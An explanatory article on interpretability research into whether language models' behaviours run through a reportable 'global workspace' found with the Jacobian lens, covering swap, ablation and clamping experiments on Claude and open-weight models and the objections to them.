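# Do Language Models' Behaviours Run Through Their Reportable Workspace or Through Automatic Circuits?

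## What it means for a behaviour to run through a reportable workspace

Large language models, such as Anthropic's Claude, are neural networks that write text one fragment at a time. Interpretability research studies what happens inside them between the input and the output. When a model declines a request for instructions on making a poisonous gas, for example, a researcher who inspects its internal activity before the reply begins might find the words "dangerous" and "illegal" there. The researcher can't tell from this reading alone whether those words caused the refusal, in which case the model would have complied without them, or merely accompanied a refusal that another part of the network produced.

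Anyone who hopes to monitor a model by reading the words represented inside it, or to change its behaviour by editing them, needs to know whether the behaviour depends on those words. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) made the question more precise. It reported that Claude models keep a small set of internal representations that they can name, hold in mind on instruction and reason with, amid a much larger volume of processing that they cannot report. One example resembles the refusal case. A user mentions having taken 8,000 mg of Tylenol, a dangerous overdose, and says "all my pain is gone". At the word "is", before the user has asked for anything, the words readable inside the model include "unsafe", "dangerous" and "WARNING". With a dose of 1,000 mg, they are "safely", "safe" and "maximum". The words clearly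 track the danger, but finding out whether a cautious reply depends on them requires changing the words and observing the reply.

The term "workspace" comes from neuroscience. Global workspace theory, which Bernard Baars introduced in 1988, describes the brain as a set of specialised processors for vision, movement, language and so on, working in parallel and largely in isolation. Information becomes consciously accessible when it enters a shared, limited-capacity channel that all these processors can read. Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues (2026), in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, add that this entry is abrupt in the brain, where, about 250 milliseconds after a stimulus, activity either spreads widely and sustains itself or dies away. The theory contributes a list of functions to the study of language models. Workspace contents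 can be reported, deliberately controlled and used in many different tasks, while routine processing goes on without them.

The claim about language models concerns only those functions. Neither Gurnee and colleagues nor Anthropic's plain-language summary, *A global workspace in language models* (2026), takes a position on whether a model feels anything. The neuroscientist Erik Hoel objects in *Anthropic runs like Wile E. Coyote into the brick wall of consciousness* that the method gives an unfalsifiable way of tracking consciousness. Even if he is right, researchers can still edit these representations and see which behaviours change.

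### Turning an activation into words

A language model first splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. At each token's position it keeps a vector, a list of usually several thousand numbers, which researchers call the residual stream. The vector passes through a stack of layers, each of which reads it and adds an update. Within a layer, attention blocks bring in information from earlier positions, and multilayer perceptron blocks compute on what the position already holds. At the first layer the vector contains little more than the identity of the current token. After the last layer the model multiplies the vector by a fixed table, the unembedding matrix W_U, which has one row for each token in the vocabulary. This gives every token a score, and the softmax function converts the scores into probabilities for the next token.

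The unembedding can reliably decode only the final vector. The vectors in between, called activations, hold intermediate results. A "lens" is a method for translating an activation into words.

The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, translates an activation by its effect on what the model goes on to say. Take the residual stream h_ℓ,t at layer ℓ and position t, and nudge it slightly. The nudge travels through the remaining layers and shifts the final vectors at position t and at every later position t′. For small nudges the relation is close to linear, and a matrix of partial derivatives, the Jacobian, describes it: each entry gives the shift in one final coordinate per unit of nudge in one earlier coordinate. Gurnee and colleagues compute these matrices on a thousand stretches of ordinary text, each 128 tokens long, and take the average:

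J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t, over prompts, positions t, and all positions t′ ≥ t

There is one such matrix per layer, and it needs computing only once for a given model. To read an activation, they let the matrix stand in for all the layers that remain and then apply the model's usual last steps:

lens(h_ℓ) = softmax(W_U norm(J_ℓ h_ℓ))

Here "norm" is the rescaling the model applies before the unembedding. Sorting the scores gives the readout, a ranked list of words. If "dangerous" is near the top, then on average over those thousand texts, activations of this kind make the model more likely to say "dangerous" now or later.

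A Jacobian from a single text mixes the model's general readiness to say a word if the occasion arose with the effects of that particular text. Averaging over many texts isolates the general readiness. Suppose a nudge along one direction in the residual stream raises the score of "dangerous" by 1 in nearly every text. A nudge along a second direction raises the score by 5 in texts where the word is about to come next anyway, and lowers it by 5 in equally many others. In a single text where the word is about to come next, the second direction would look like the better representation of "dangerous". Averaged over all the texts, the first direction's effect stays at about 1 and the second's falls to 0.

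Each token w also has its own J-lens vector at each layer, v_w = J_ℓᵀ u_w, which is the corresponding row of W_U J_ℓ. Here u_w is the token's row in the unembedding, adjusted for the final rescaling. A small change δ to the activation alters the score of w by about v_w · δ on average, so among changes of a given length, one along v_w raises the score most. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) proves that, because averaging is linear, the averaged vector is still the exact direction of steepest first-order increase on average across contexts. This result covers only small changes and averages, so in a particular prompt the same vector may have a larger effect, a smaller one or none.

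The older logit lens applies the unembedding directly to the intermediate activation, which is the same as replacing J_ℓ with the identity matrix. It becomes unreliable in earlier layers, where the model uses different coordinates. The tuned lens trains a translation for each layer to match the model's final output, so it tends to show the answer early and skip the steps that lead to it.

An explainer on Hugging Face, *J-Space* (2026), shows the difference between the logit lens and the J-lens on Gemma 3 4B, a small open model with 34 layers. For the prompt "FACT: the animal that spins webs has", the logit lens showed "spider" only after layer 26. The J-lens ranked "spiders" first from layer 22 to layer 24, then shifted to "legs" and "claws" at layer 25. The J-lens's advantage is a matter of degree, since Gurnee and colleagues find that the logit lens captures much of the same structure in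 later layers.

*A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (Ostrow, Qian and colleagues, 2026) shows that the J-lens preferentially picks out "coherent features". These are, roughly, directions along which a small disturbance grows strongly as it passes through the network, and in a similar way from place to place. The paper takes no position on whether such features amount to a global workspace. Its result is a reason to interpret blank readouts with care, because a model could hold and use information in a form whose effect on the output varies between contexts, and the lens's average over contexts would then largely cancel that effect.

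### The J-space, its size and its layers

The vocabulary has more tokens than the residual stream has dimensions, so each layer has more J-lens vectors than dimensions. Together these vectors can span the whole residual stream, which means that some weighted sum of them reproduces any activation. Gurnee and colleagues therefore look for activations that need only a few of the vectors. They define the J-space as the set of activations that can be written as a sum of at most k J-lens vectors with non-negative weights, and they usually set k no higher than 25. Geometrically, the J-space is a collection of cones, one for every possible choice of k vectors. It does not occupy a separate part of the network, because the units that carry it also carry everything else.

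The J-space captures only part of most activations. An activation's J-space component is the nearest point in the J-space, and the remainder is the rest of the activation. In practice, the component is found with an approximate search called gradient pursuit.

Whether part of an activation counts as "outside the J-space" depends on k, the number of word vectors allowed in the approximation. Suppose the residual stream has three dimensions, two words have the vectors v_s = (1, 0, 0) and v_t = (0.6, 0.8, 0), and the activation is h = (3, 0.8, 5). If k is 1, the closest approximation is (3, 0, 0) and the remainder is (0, 0.8, 5). If k is 2, the approximation becomes 2.4 v_s + 1 v_t = (3, 0.8, 0) and the remainder shrinks to (0, 0, 5). If a third word has the vector (0, 0, 1) and k is 3, there is no remainder. Gurnee and colleagues call the choice of k "somewhat arbitrary", and they vary it between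 experiments. They use 16 vectors to split some concepts and 25 to split others, and they remove the top 10 when they suppress the workspace broadly.

To support the figure of 25, *J-Space* added J-lens vectors to the reconstruction of an activation until the next one helped less than a control set of random directions would. This happened almost at once in the first third of the network, while in the middle layers the median number of vectors settled at around 25. That many J-lens vectors never accounted for more than 10% of the variance in the activations, after subtracting what random directions explained. *J-Space* points out that this does not mean they occupy a tenth of the dimensions or hold a tenth of the information. Variance measures how much the activations change, and a component that changes little can still determine what the model does.

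Sparse autoencoders, networks that learn a large dictionary of directions from a model's activations, gave a similar result. Setting aside directions that simply promote the next word, at most about 15% of the dictionary aligned sharply with a few J-lens vectors. Much of the rest dealt with bookkeeping. For instance, one direction responded to the first digit of a page range in an academic citation.

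Twenty-five active vectors also don't amount to twenty-five separate thoughts. Gurnee and colleagues had the model read lists of 80 words and checked, at each comma, which list words were among the top 25 of the readout. When the words were unrelated, about six of the words already read were present at any moment across all the middle layers combined, and only one or two at a single layer. When the words came from one category, such as animals, nearly the entire list was present after the first few items, including animals the model had not yet read. The model seems to hold the category, which activates many animal words. Dehaene and colleagues note that 25 exceeds the usual estimate of three or four items for human working memory, and suspect that the method inflates the count by including such related words.

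The J-space has these properties only in the "workspace" layers, which run from about 38% to 92% of the model's depth in Claude Sonnet 4.5. Readouts from earlier layers are mostly noise, while those from later, "motor" layers switch to the next token. Several statistics change at about the same depths. The J-lens is nearly useless for predicting the model's next token in most of the early layers and suddenly good at it in the last few. In between, the same word tends to stay at the top of the readout across neighbouring positions, as one would expect of a topic or a plan.

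All of those statistics come from the J-lens, so finding nothing in the early layers might reflect a failure of the lens. To check this without the lens, the researchers blended the input vectors of two country names in varying proportions, placed the blend in sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit ___", and followed the activation through the layers. In the early layers, the activation changed smoothly with the proportions. From around layer 38, it stayed close to one country or the other and flipped between them at a threshold. This is decent independent support for the lower boundary. The upper boundary has less support, and the researchers concede that they drew it somewhat after the fact.

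Whether other models have the same bands is in dispute. The newsletter article *Anthropic's global workvibes theory* reports Hoel's objection that there is no clear three-part structure when Anthropic's released code is run on open-weight models. It also reports that Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind got more positive results when he tried to replicate the findings on one such model. So the limits of 38 and 92 are best taken as facts about Sonnet 4.5.

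Evidence that a behaviour depends on the workspace has to come from the middle layers and involve words other than the ones the model is about to produce. In the last layers, the J-lens vectors almost coincide with the rows of the unembedding, which every word the model writes has to pass through. An edit there that changes a refusal may only have blocked the word "sorry".

### Editing the workspace

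The main tool for such evidence is the swap, which exchanges the amounts of two J-lens vectors in an activation. Put the two vectors side by side as the columns of a matrix V = [v_s v_t], with s for the source word and t for the target. Compute the coordinates c = V†h, where V† is the pseudoinverse of V: it gives the two weights with which v_s and v_t together best reproduce h. Let σ(c) be the same two numbers in reverse order. The edited activation is

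h′ = h + V(σ(c) − c)

In the toy case, the two weights found above are c = (2.4, 1). Swapping them gives (1, 2.4), which lowers the source weight by 1.4 and raises the target weight by 1.4. This changes the residual stream by −1.4 × (1, 0, 0) + 1.4 × (0.6, 0.8, 0) = (−0.56, 1.12, 0), so h′ = (2.44, 1.92, 5). The third coordinate stays at 5 because neither word's vector has a component in that direction.

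The swap uses the pseudoinverse because J-lens vectors overlap. A simpler method would measure each word by its inner product with h, which is 3 for the source and 2.44 for the target. But much of the 2.44 comes from the source word, because v_t points partly in the direction of v_s. The swap separates the two words' shares, then exchanges them. In this example, this also exchanges the inner products, giving 2.44 for the source and 3 for the target. Because a swap involves only two vectors, its result does not depend on k.

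Ablation takes something away and puts nothing in its place. To ablate a word with vector v, one subtracts the activation's projection onto it:

h′ = h − ((v · h) / (v · v)) v

Ablating v_s from the toy activation leaves (0, 0.8, 5). Ablating v_t instead leaves (1.536, −1.152, 5) and unintentionally reduces the inner product with v_s from 3 to about 1.5. This overlap is a practical problem with real vocabularies, where removing "dangerous" also weakens "unsafe" and, to some degree, anything else that points in a similar direction. Ablation can also remove too little, since a synonym may remain strong enough to have the same effect.

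Gurnee and colleagues usually apply these edits at many token positions and across a band of layers. An edit at a single layer might have little effect, because later layers can recompute the concept from the rest of the activation and write it back.

### Present, used, or the only route

Causal mediation analysis provides terms for describing what such edits measure. Judea Pearl gave its general definitions in 2001. They cover any cause that affects an outcome partly through an intermediate variable, called the mediator. Vig and colleagues brought the method to language models in 2020, with neurons and attention heads as mediators. In the refusal example, the cause is whether the request is harmful or harmless, the outcome is how often the model refuses, and the mediator is the content of the workspace.

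The total effect is the change in refusals when the harmful request replaces the harmless one and everything inside the model responds normally. The direct effect is the change in refusals when the request becomes harmful but the workspace keeps the contents it had under the harmless one, so any change must come through other paths. The indirect effect is the change in refusals when the request stays harmless but the workspace receives the contents that the harmful request would have produced.

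Suppose that a laboratory could run all four combinations and found these refusal rates, which are invented for the purpose:

| Request | Workspace as under the harmless request | Workspace as under the harmful request |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless | 5% | 35% |
| Harmful | 55% | 95% |

The total effect is 95 − 5 = 90 percentage points, the direct effect is 55 − 5 = 50 points, and the indirect effect is 35 − 5 = 30 points. The direct and indirect effects add up to only 80 points because the two routes reinforce each other in this example, and the last 10 points appear only when both are active. The share that runs through the workspace therefore depends on how it is measured. Adding the workspace contents to a harmless request raises refusals by 30 points, a third of the total effect, while removing them from a harmful request lowers refusals by 40 points, or 44% of the total. Both figures are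 valid, so any report of partial dependence should state which experiment produced its figure.

Real edits only approximate the indirect and direct effects. Measuring the indirect effect exactly would require putting into the workspace everything the other request would have put there, but a swap exchanges only two words. Measuring the direct effect exactly would require keeping the workspace fixed throughout. Researchers approximate this by clamping, which holds chosen J-lens coordinates at their values from an unedited run. An edit may also produce an activation that no real text would, in which case the model's response is weaker evidence of how it normally works.

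In these terms, the question about the refusal divides into three claims of increasing strength. The weakest is that the content is present: "dangerous" appears in the readout for harmful requests and not for harmless ones. A readout can show only this, and the content might still track the refusal without affecting it, which Anthropic compares to a scoreboard tracking a game. An empty readout is even weaker evidence, because the J-lens has vectors only for single tokens. "Blackmail" appears as the fragment "black", and a concept with no short name may not appear at all.

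The next claim is that the model uses the content, or in mediation terms, that the indirect effect is not zero. To show this, a researcher changes the content and finds that the behaviour changes accordingly. A swap is stronger evidence than an ablation because it can shift the behaviour in a predictable direction, as when replacing "dangerous" with "safe" makes the model answer calmly and in detail. If deleting "dangerous" ends the refusals but leaves the text garbled, the edit may simply have damaged the model, and a random edit of the same size would be a useful comparison. A null result also calls for caution, because the swap may have missed the model's working representation of danger if that differs from the vector for the one word.

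The strongest claim is that the workspace is the only route, so the direct effect is zero. No indirect effect, however large, can establish this. In the invented table, the workspace clearly matters, but the model still refuses 55% of harmful requests when nothing in its workspace marks them as harmful. Those refusals would have to come from elsewhere, for instance from a refusal direction. This is a direction in activation space whose strength affects whether a model declines, and it need not match the vector of any word. A computation counts as automatic if it continues unchanged after someone edits or removes the relevant workspace contents.

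To support the claim that the workspace is the only route, a researcher has to block the content from the workspace in every form it might take, including synonyms and representations at later layers, and then find that the behaviour no longer responds to the request. Even that result leaves some doubt about how to describe the route, because the J-space only approximates whatever workspace the model has. An effect that survives the block may have travelled through an automatic circuit, or through a part of the workspace that the J-lens has no word for.

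## Naming a thought and inferring an unstated fact

The best evidence that any behaviour is workspace-mediated comes from two simple tasks. In one, the model names something the user has asked it to think of. In the other, it answers a question that depends on a fact neither the question nor the answer mentions. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* tests both tasks with swaps, then with a stricter experiment that changes a concept's remainder while holding its J-space component fixed. The stricter experiment approximately measures the direct effect, which swaps alone can't do.

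### Soccer becomes rugby

With the first prompt, the model has to think of an item from a category, such as a sport or a country, and then name it in one word. In one run, "Soccer" was prominent in the readout at the colon just before Sonnet 4.5 answered "Soccer". When Gurnee and colleagues swapped the J-lens vectors for "Soccer" and "Rugby" at every token position, the model answered "Rugby" instead.

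They repeated this across fourteen categories. They chose replacements at random from items outside the model's ten most likely answers, so that a swap could not succeed just by boosting an answer that was already likely. After the swap, the replacement was among the model's five most likely words in 88% of trials.

The model was about to name a sport anyway, so this swap may only have changed the word it was preparing to output. A second experiment separated the edit from the report. The researchers told the model that someone may have planted a thought in its activations, asked what it detected, and started its reply with a claim that it had detected something. With nothing planted, the model's most likely next word was "elephant". The same word appeared in the readout much earlier, at a comma in the user's message, which suggested that the model draws its answer from J-space contents at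 those earlier positions.

To check, they added a single J-lens vector, such as the one for "lightning", across the tokens of the user's message. The model reported the injected concept on most trials. It wrote "lightning" only where the reply called for the name of the thought. If the vector simply forced its word into the output, the word would have appeared elsewhere in the reply too.

### Eight legs become six

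To complete the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the model has to recall that spiders spin webs and then that spiders have eight legs. "Spider" appears in the readouts of the middle layers although it is in neither the prompt nor the answer. When Gurnee and colleagues swapped "spider" for "ant", the model's top answer changed from "8" to "6". The edit did not specify "6", so later layers had to use "ant" to look up the number of legs.

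The researchers ran 50 of these two-hop prompts, each time replacing the unstated step with a random alternative from the same category. The swap made the answer matching the replacement rank first on 54% of trials with Haiku 4.5 and 70% with each of Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

Two individual examples go beyond factual recall. Given the line "The soldier marched into the night," the model plans its rhyme in advance, and "fight" is in the readout before the second line begins. When "fight" is swapped for "light", the second line ends "morning light" instead of "the coming fight", so the edit changes the word before the rhyme as well as the rhyme. In the other example, the model has to choose A or B after learning whether its last choice made it happy or sad. At the end of the prompt, the readout contains words like "repeat" after a happy outcome and "switch" after a sad one, and exchanging them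 reverses the choice.

Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind reviewed these results in the invited commentary that also includes remarks by Dehaene and colleagues. He found the multi-step swaps the most persuasive part of the paper and singled out the A/B choice. He saw no good reason for a full stop to encode "repeat" or "switch" unless the model computes a strategy there and uses it later.

The swap in the spider example might have changed the answer directly, with no second step of recall, because related words tend to have similar vectors. The vector for "spider" might contain a little of the vector for "8", and the one for "ant" a little of "6". Gurnee and colleagues tested this by swapping the intermediate words and the answer words separately, over different ranges of layers. If the intermediate swap worked only by changing the answer directly, both swaps should start to work at the same depth.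 The intermediate swap took effect a median of about 17% earlier in the network, which is evidence against this explanation.

Nanda considers a subtler version of the same explanation, in which the output vector for "Paris" is roughly the one for "France" plus a general "capital city" direction. A model asked for the capital of the country that makes champagne could then work out "something French" and "a capital city" in parallel and add them, without an intermediate step. He thinks the layer comparison makes this unlikely for Claude, because in the workspace layers swapping the intermediate, "France", has more effect than swapping the answer, "Paris". If both swaps worked only by changing a shared "French" component, they should have about the same effect.

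A related experiment tested whether a single representation can feed many different operations, which is what "broadcast" means in global workspace theory. The researchers wrote prompts asking for the capital, language or continent of France, and made the same swap in each, replacing the representation of "France" with that of "China". The model then gave China's capital, language and continent. Over 192 trials with countries, months, animals and number words, the answer matching the swapped-in concept ranked first 76 times, or 40%. Doubling the swap's strength raised the count to 101. The swap worked best for countries and worst for number words.

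Failures were concentrated in trials where the source word's vector was weak before the edit. This is partly because a swap only exchanges the amounts already present, so it changes little when there is little to exchange. But 91 trials still failed at double strength, and in those the model may have used a representation that the single-word vector doesn't match. The 70% for two-hop facts is therefore not a general success rate for editing a model's thoughts.

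Nanda suggests why a model would learn shared representations like these. Studies of factual recall suggest that when a model processes "Michael Jordan", it retrieves basketball, Chicago and many other associations at the word "Jordan", before it is clear which fact will be relevant. Many later circuits may use "basketball", so it is efficient for all of them to read it from one consistent direction. If only one circuit produces a concept and only one other circuit uses it, the two can use any direction. On this view, the number of circuits that might use a piece of information should help predict whether it passes through the workspace.

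### Splitting a concept and clamping half of it

So far the swaps show that the model uses J-space contents, but not whether a representation of "ant" outside the J-space would have worked just as well. To find out, Gurnee and colleagues built representations of concepts without using the lens and divided them in two.

For the report task, the researchers gave the model the prompt "Tell me about" followed by a concept, such as rugby. They recorded the residual stream just before the reply and subtracted the average over 100 other concepts, which left the part of the activation distinctive of that concept. For the two-hop task, they averaged activations over prompts that hinted at the same unstated concept through different clues and asked different questions about it, then subtracted the average over all the concepts. They varied the questions to keep any one answer from dominating the vector.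 If every prompt about spiders had asked about legs, the vector for "spider" would also have contained a large component for "8".

They then used gradient pursuit to find each vector's J-space component, with 16 J-lens vectors for report and 25 for reasoning. The component was small, accounting for a median of 6–7% of the variance of the report vectors and typically 10–15% for the reasoning vectors.

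Next they repeated the swaps one part at a time, exchanging either the two concepts' J-space components or their remainders. Finally, they repeated the remainder swap with the relevant J-lens coordinates clamped. For reasoning, they clamped the coordinates of every word in the intermediate concept's J-space component, plus those of the word that names that concept.

| What the edit exchanges | Report: replacement among the top five words | Reasoning, 90 prompts: matching answer ranked first |
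|---|---|---|
| Plain J-lens vectors | 88% | 60% |
| J-space components | 59% | 61% |
| Remainders | 5% | 28% |
| Remainders, with J-lens coordinates clamped | 0% | 6% |

The injected-thought experiment showed the same pattern. Injecting the J-space component led the model to report the injected thought nearly as often as injecting a plain J-lens vector did. Injecting the remainder produced few reports, even at several times the strength, and almost none when the clamp was applied.

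The last number in the table matters most because the reasoning result is ambiguous without the clamp. In that condition, remainders changed the answer on 28% of prompts, nearly half the rate for J-space components. The remainder of "ant" might act directly on whatever circuit recalls the number of legs. Or later layers might use the remainder to recompute "ant" and write it into the J-space, which would then change the answer. The clamp blocks only the second route. With it, success fell from 28% to 6%, so most of the remainder's effect depended on the J-space coordinates being free to change.

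The 61% shows that a route through the J-space exists. Only the clamped figure indicates how much travels by other routes, and here it is little. The amount may still be above zero, since 6% of 90 prompts is about five, and the 95% confidence interval on a count that small runs from roughly 2% to 12%.

The clamped result for report is weaker evidence than the one for reasoning, even though it looks cleaner, at zero. The clamp applied at every position and layer. If that includes the last few layers, where J-lens vectors nearly match the unembedding, then clamping "Rugby" also holds down the score of the word "Rugby", and the model could not have said it whatever route the concept had taken. The reasoning clamp is better able to reveal another route, because it holds "ant" and its associates in place but leaves "6" free to rise. A few prompts may be exceptions, since a clamp on words associated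 with China, for instance, could include "Beijing".

### The attention heads that carry a thought forward

In the injected-thought experiment, the researchers inject the concept in the user's message, and the model names it later in its reply. In a transformer, only attention can carry the concept between those positions. Each attention block contains many heads, and each head has its own weights that determine which positions it reads from and what it copies.

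Gurnee and colleagues searched the workspace layers for heads whose weights favour J-lens vectors. They scored each head on how strongly it amplifies these vectors compared with random directions, and on whether it keeps them distinct, so that the vector for "lightning" comes out closer to "lightning" than to other words. They called the top 1% "broadcast heads". As a control, they repeated the search after randomly rotating the whole set of J-lens vectors, which preserves their lengths and the angles between them. The best heads for the rotated set scored much lower on both measures.

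Silencing the broadcast heads reduced the rate at which the model reported injected thoughts from 0.54 to 0.09, while silencing the same number of random heads in the same layers left the rate intact. Silencing the broadcast heads had little effect on the model's ordinary predictions. Its most likely next word changed at 5% of positions, compared with 2% for the random heads. The drop in reporting is therefore hard to attribute to general damage.

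The researchers picked these heads from the model's weights, without looking at which ones affected reports. The result therefore complements the swaps, where the choice of vector and the measured effect both involve the model's outputs. However, it covers only content that has to move between positions. If the model resolves a two-hop fact at a single token, it may not need broadcast heads.

### A lens built from outputs

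Pushing on a word's J-lens vector makes the model say the word, which is hardly surprising given how the lens is defined. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (Yan, Ding and colleagues, 2026) describes the lens as a first-order causal map from activations to expected future outputs. Gurnee and colleagues accept that some relationship with verbal report follows from the lens's definition.

The problem is worse for the split test than for the plain swaps. When the search fits a concept with 16 J-lens vectors, it leaves a remainder r that is nearly at right angles to all 16, because any overlap would have gone into the fit. In the earlier toy case, the remainder (0, 0, 5) has an inner product of zero with both word vectors. So if "rugby" is one of the 16 words used to fit the concept of rugby, the remainder's approximate average effect on the score of "rugby", v_rugby · r, is close to zero.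 A success rate of 5% is about what we would expect from the definition of the lens.

Wang and Reid (2026), in *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens*, ran the experiments on Huginn, a 3.5-billion-parameter model with a different architecture, which passes its activations repeatedly through the same four layers. Report swaps succeeded on 124 of 126 trials, a higher rate than any Gurnee and colleagues recorded, but two-hop swaps succeeded on only 5 of 90. Huginn answered only 25 of those 90 questions correctly without an edit, but even so, the swaps gave near-perfect control over what it said and very little over its reasoning.

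The objection is much weaker against the two-hop swaps. The definition of the lens doesn't make the vector for "ant" raise the score of "6" in a sentence about webs. The lens is averaged over a thousand unrelated texts, and "ant" has no general tendency to produce "6" across them. The "6" appears because later layers apply the question to the swapped-in word, so the 61% and the 6% in the reasoning column deserve more weight than the larger contrast in the report column.

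### Strength per unit and strength in practice

A second objection concerns the size of the edits. In the report tests, Gurnee and colleagues rescaled every edit to move the activation by the same distance, whichever part of the concept vector it used. Before rescaling, the J-space component has 6–7% of the variance and therefore about a quarter of the vector's length, because length is proportional to the square root of variance. The remainder has about 97% of the length. Making the two equal enlarges the J-space component almost fourfold relative to the remainder.

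The comparison of 59% with 5% therefore measures each part's effect per unit of strength. A rough correction is to assume that success rises in proportion to strength and multiply each figure by the part's natural length. This gives about 15 against 5, so the J-space component still leads, but by three to one instead of twelve to one. Success rates don't scale this way, so the correction only shows how much of the contrast could come from the rescaling.

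The main text describes this rescaling only for the report tests. If the two-hop swaps left the parts at their natural sizes, then the 61% and 28% figures reflect what each part contributes in practice. The clamp also shows that the remainder has little effect of its own when the J-space can't respond, and that finding doesn't depend on enlarging the J-space component.

Anthropic says that J-space patterns mediate performance on these tasks "despite being smaller in magnitude than other representations". One mechanism is that, in the workspace layers, the next multilayer perceptron block amplifies J-lens vectors up to about ten times as much as random directions, so a small J-space component could outweigh a larger non-J-space component in later layers. The output directions of single neurons are not amplified in this way. The amplification measurement is also partly circular, because Ostrow,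 Qian and colleagues found that the lens favours directions along which small disturbances grow.

Ablation gives a more direct idea of how much a direction normally contributes, because it removes only what is already there. Wang and Reid tried it on Qwen3.6-27B, an open-weight model with 64 layers. They took 36 prompts that the model answered correctly and, in layers 24 to 48, removed the J-lens direction for the concept each prompt was about. The model still answered 26 correctly. Removing the direction for an unrelated word never changed an answer.

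So Qwen does normally use the direction, though 72% of its answers survive without it. Those answers may not have taken an automatic route. Nanda expects averaging over texts to produce noisy directions, so that ablating one removes only part of the concept. Related words may also compensate for the loss. Still, a reader who had seen only the swap results on Claude would probably have expected far fewer answers to survive.

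### Pathways that only an edit would open

The third objection applies to any experiment that edits part of an activation. The edit can change the model's behaviour through a pathway the model wasn't using, as Makelov, Lange and Nanda showed in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023).

In a hypothetical activation with two coordinates, the first is 3 in prompts about spiders and 1 in prompts about ants, but no later layer reads it. The second is always 0, though a later layer would respond if it changed. An experimenter edits an ant prompt's activation so that its component along the diagonal direction (1, 1) matches a spider prompt's. This moves the activation from (1, 0) to (2, 1), so the later layer responds and the output changes. The edit has converted a difference that no later layer reads into a signal on a pathway that is normally inactive, but the experimenter would wrongly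 conclude that the model stores "spider" along the diagonal.

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024), Wu, Geiger and colleagues showed that the earlier paper's definition of an illusion also covers some explanations most researchers would accept. They attributed the cases found in practice to how that paper's experiments trained and evaluated the directions. Neither side disputes that an edit can, in principle, activate a dormant pathway.

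The mathematics of the J-lens partly protects it from the illusion, which needs a direction that mixes an unread component with a dormant one. If changes along some direction d have no effect on the output on average, then J_ℓ d = 0. Since v_w = J_ℓᵀ u_w, it follows that v_w · d = 0, so J-lens vectors have no component along such a direction. In the example, a J-lens vector could point only along the second coordinate. That coordinate is 0 for both spiders and ants, so the readout would show no difference between them and there would be nothing to swap.

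The protection is incomplete because it holds only for averages and small changes. A pathway that is active in most texts may be inactive in a particular prompt about webs. A J-lens vector may also combine several pathways that later layers read, only one of which the model normally uses to represent "spider". The swap would then write to all of them and have a larger effect than "spider" normally has. This would inflate the success rates, but the route would still be real. The two-hop swaps still persuaded Nanda, a co-author of the 2023 paper.

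### Results on other models

All the evidence for the strongest claims so far comes from Claude, whose weights Anthropic does not publish. Outside researchers have had to use open-weight models, and their results are mixed.

Nanda and two colleagues, who had seen an advance draft, built a lens for the same 27-billion-parameter Qwen model, using 25 short texts instead of a thousand. They found a weak positive effect in the report experiment, and their multilingual tests succeeded. Their tests of rhyme planning and arithmetic failed, which Nanda thinks may be due to the team's own errors or a less capable model.

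The two-hop result is troubling because swapping the answer word shifted Qwen's answers more than swapping the intermediate word throughout, although the intermediate swap did have some effect. On Claude, the intermediate swap was more effective in the workspace layers, which was the main evidence that it did not work by inserting the answer directly. Nanda suspects that the facts Qwen could recall were too easy, with pairs like France and Paris whose vectors are closely related. If so, his test is weak evidence about harder chains of inference. Still, nobody has yet reproduced the Claude comparison, and without that control the spider result could be just an association between words.

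Wang and Reid got higher numbers from the same model, with a lens fitted on a thousand texts. Report swaps brought the replacement into the top five on 69% of trials. The test with one country and many questions succeeded on 80 of 192 trials, almost the same as the 76 on Claude. Two-hop swaps succeeded on 47 of 90 prompts, a respectable result given that the unedited model answered only 57 correctly. But if Nanda is right about easy facts, some of those 47 swaps could have carried in the answer itself.

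The injected-thought experiment did not carry over to Qwen. No injected concept rose above rank 173 among Qwen's possible next words at any strength Wang and Reid used. The only model in their study that could name injected concepts was Ouro, which has a tenth as many parameters but is trained to produce readable words at several intermediate stages. It put the injected concept first 31% of the time. Evidently, a model may be unable to report a planted thought even when a word it is already preparing can be redirected. Both work in Claude, for reasons that remain unclear.

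Some edits to small models fail because they are made at the wrong layer. *MicroLens* (2026) tested Gemma-3-4B-it on prompts that ask for an antonym. Replacing "undue" with "rural", at four times the normal strength, made the model answer "urban", but only at layers 18 to 20 of its 34. At layer 12, the lens showed only formatting at the edited position. From layer 21 on, later tokens already carried the word, and changing it at its original position made no difference.

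For the word "comfortable", swapping failed at every layer. The lens first ranked the word among its top five at layer 23, when the concept no longer influenced the answer. The failed swap is not evidence that the model found the antonym automatically, because the lens may have failed to detect "comfortable" while it still mattered.

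## Spanish prose and line breaks: one piece of information, two routes

A failed swap is weak evidence that a behaviour is automatic, because the edit may have missed the representation the behaviour uses. The evidence is stronger if the same edit, on the same text, changes another behaviour that depends on the same information. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* reports two experiments of this kind on Sonnet 4.5, one on a passage's language and one on its line length.

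### Swapping Spanish for French

In the language experiment, the model reads a short prose passage whose language is obvious, although the text never names it. The researchers then set a task that depends on the language, and swap the J-lens vectors for the true language and another one across the tokens of the question. These are the results for one Spanish passage, with "Spanish" and "French" exchanged:

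| Task | Answer without the swap | Answer after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Name the passage's language | Spanish | French |
| Name a famous author in that language | Gabriel García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
| Give its word for "hello" | Hola | Bonjour |
| Name the currency used before the euro | Peseta | Franc |
| Continue the passage | Fluent Spanish | Fluent Spanish |
| Say whether the passage switches languages (with a French sentence inserted) | Yes | Yes |

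Across eight passages, the answers in the first four rows followed the swap on essentially every trial, while the continuation and the detection of the foreign sentence hardly changed. With only eight passages, if each counts as one trial, even a result with no changes would be compatible with a true rate of change of up to about 32%.

"Spanish" appeared among the top three words of the readout about equally often whatever the task. The swap gives no evidence that the word kept the prose in Spanish when the model continued the passage, though someone reading the lens could reasonably have assumed that it did.

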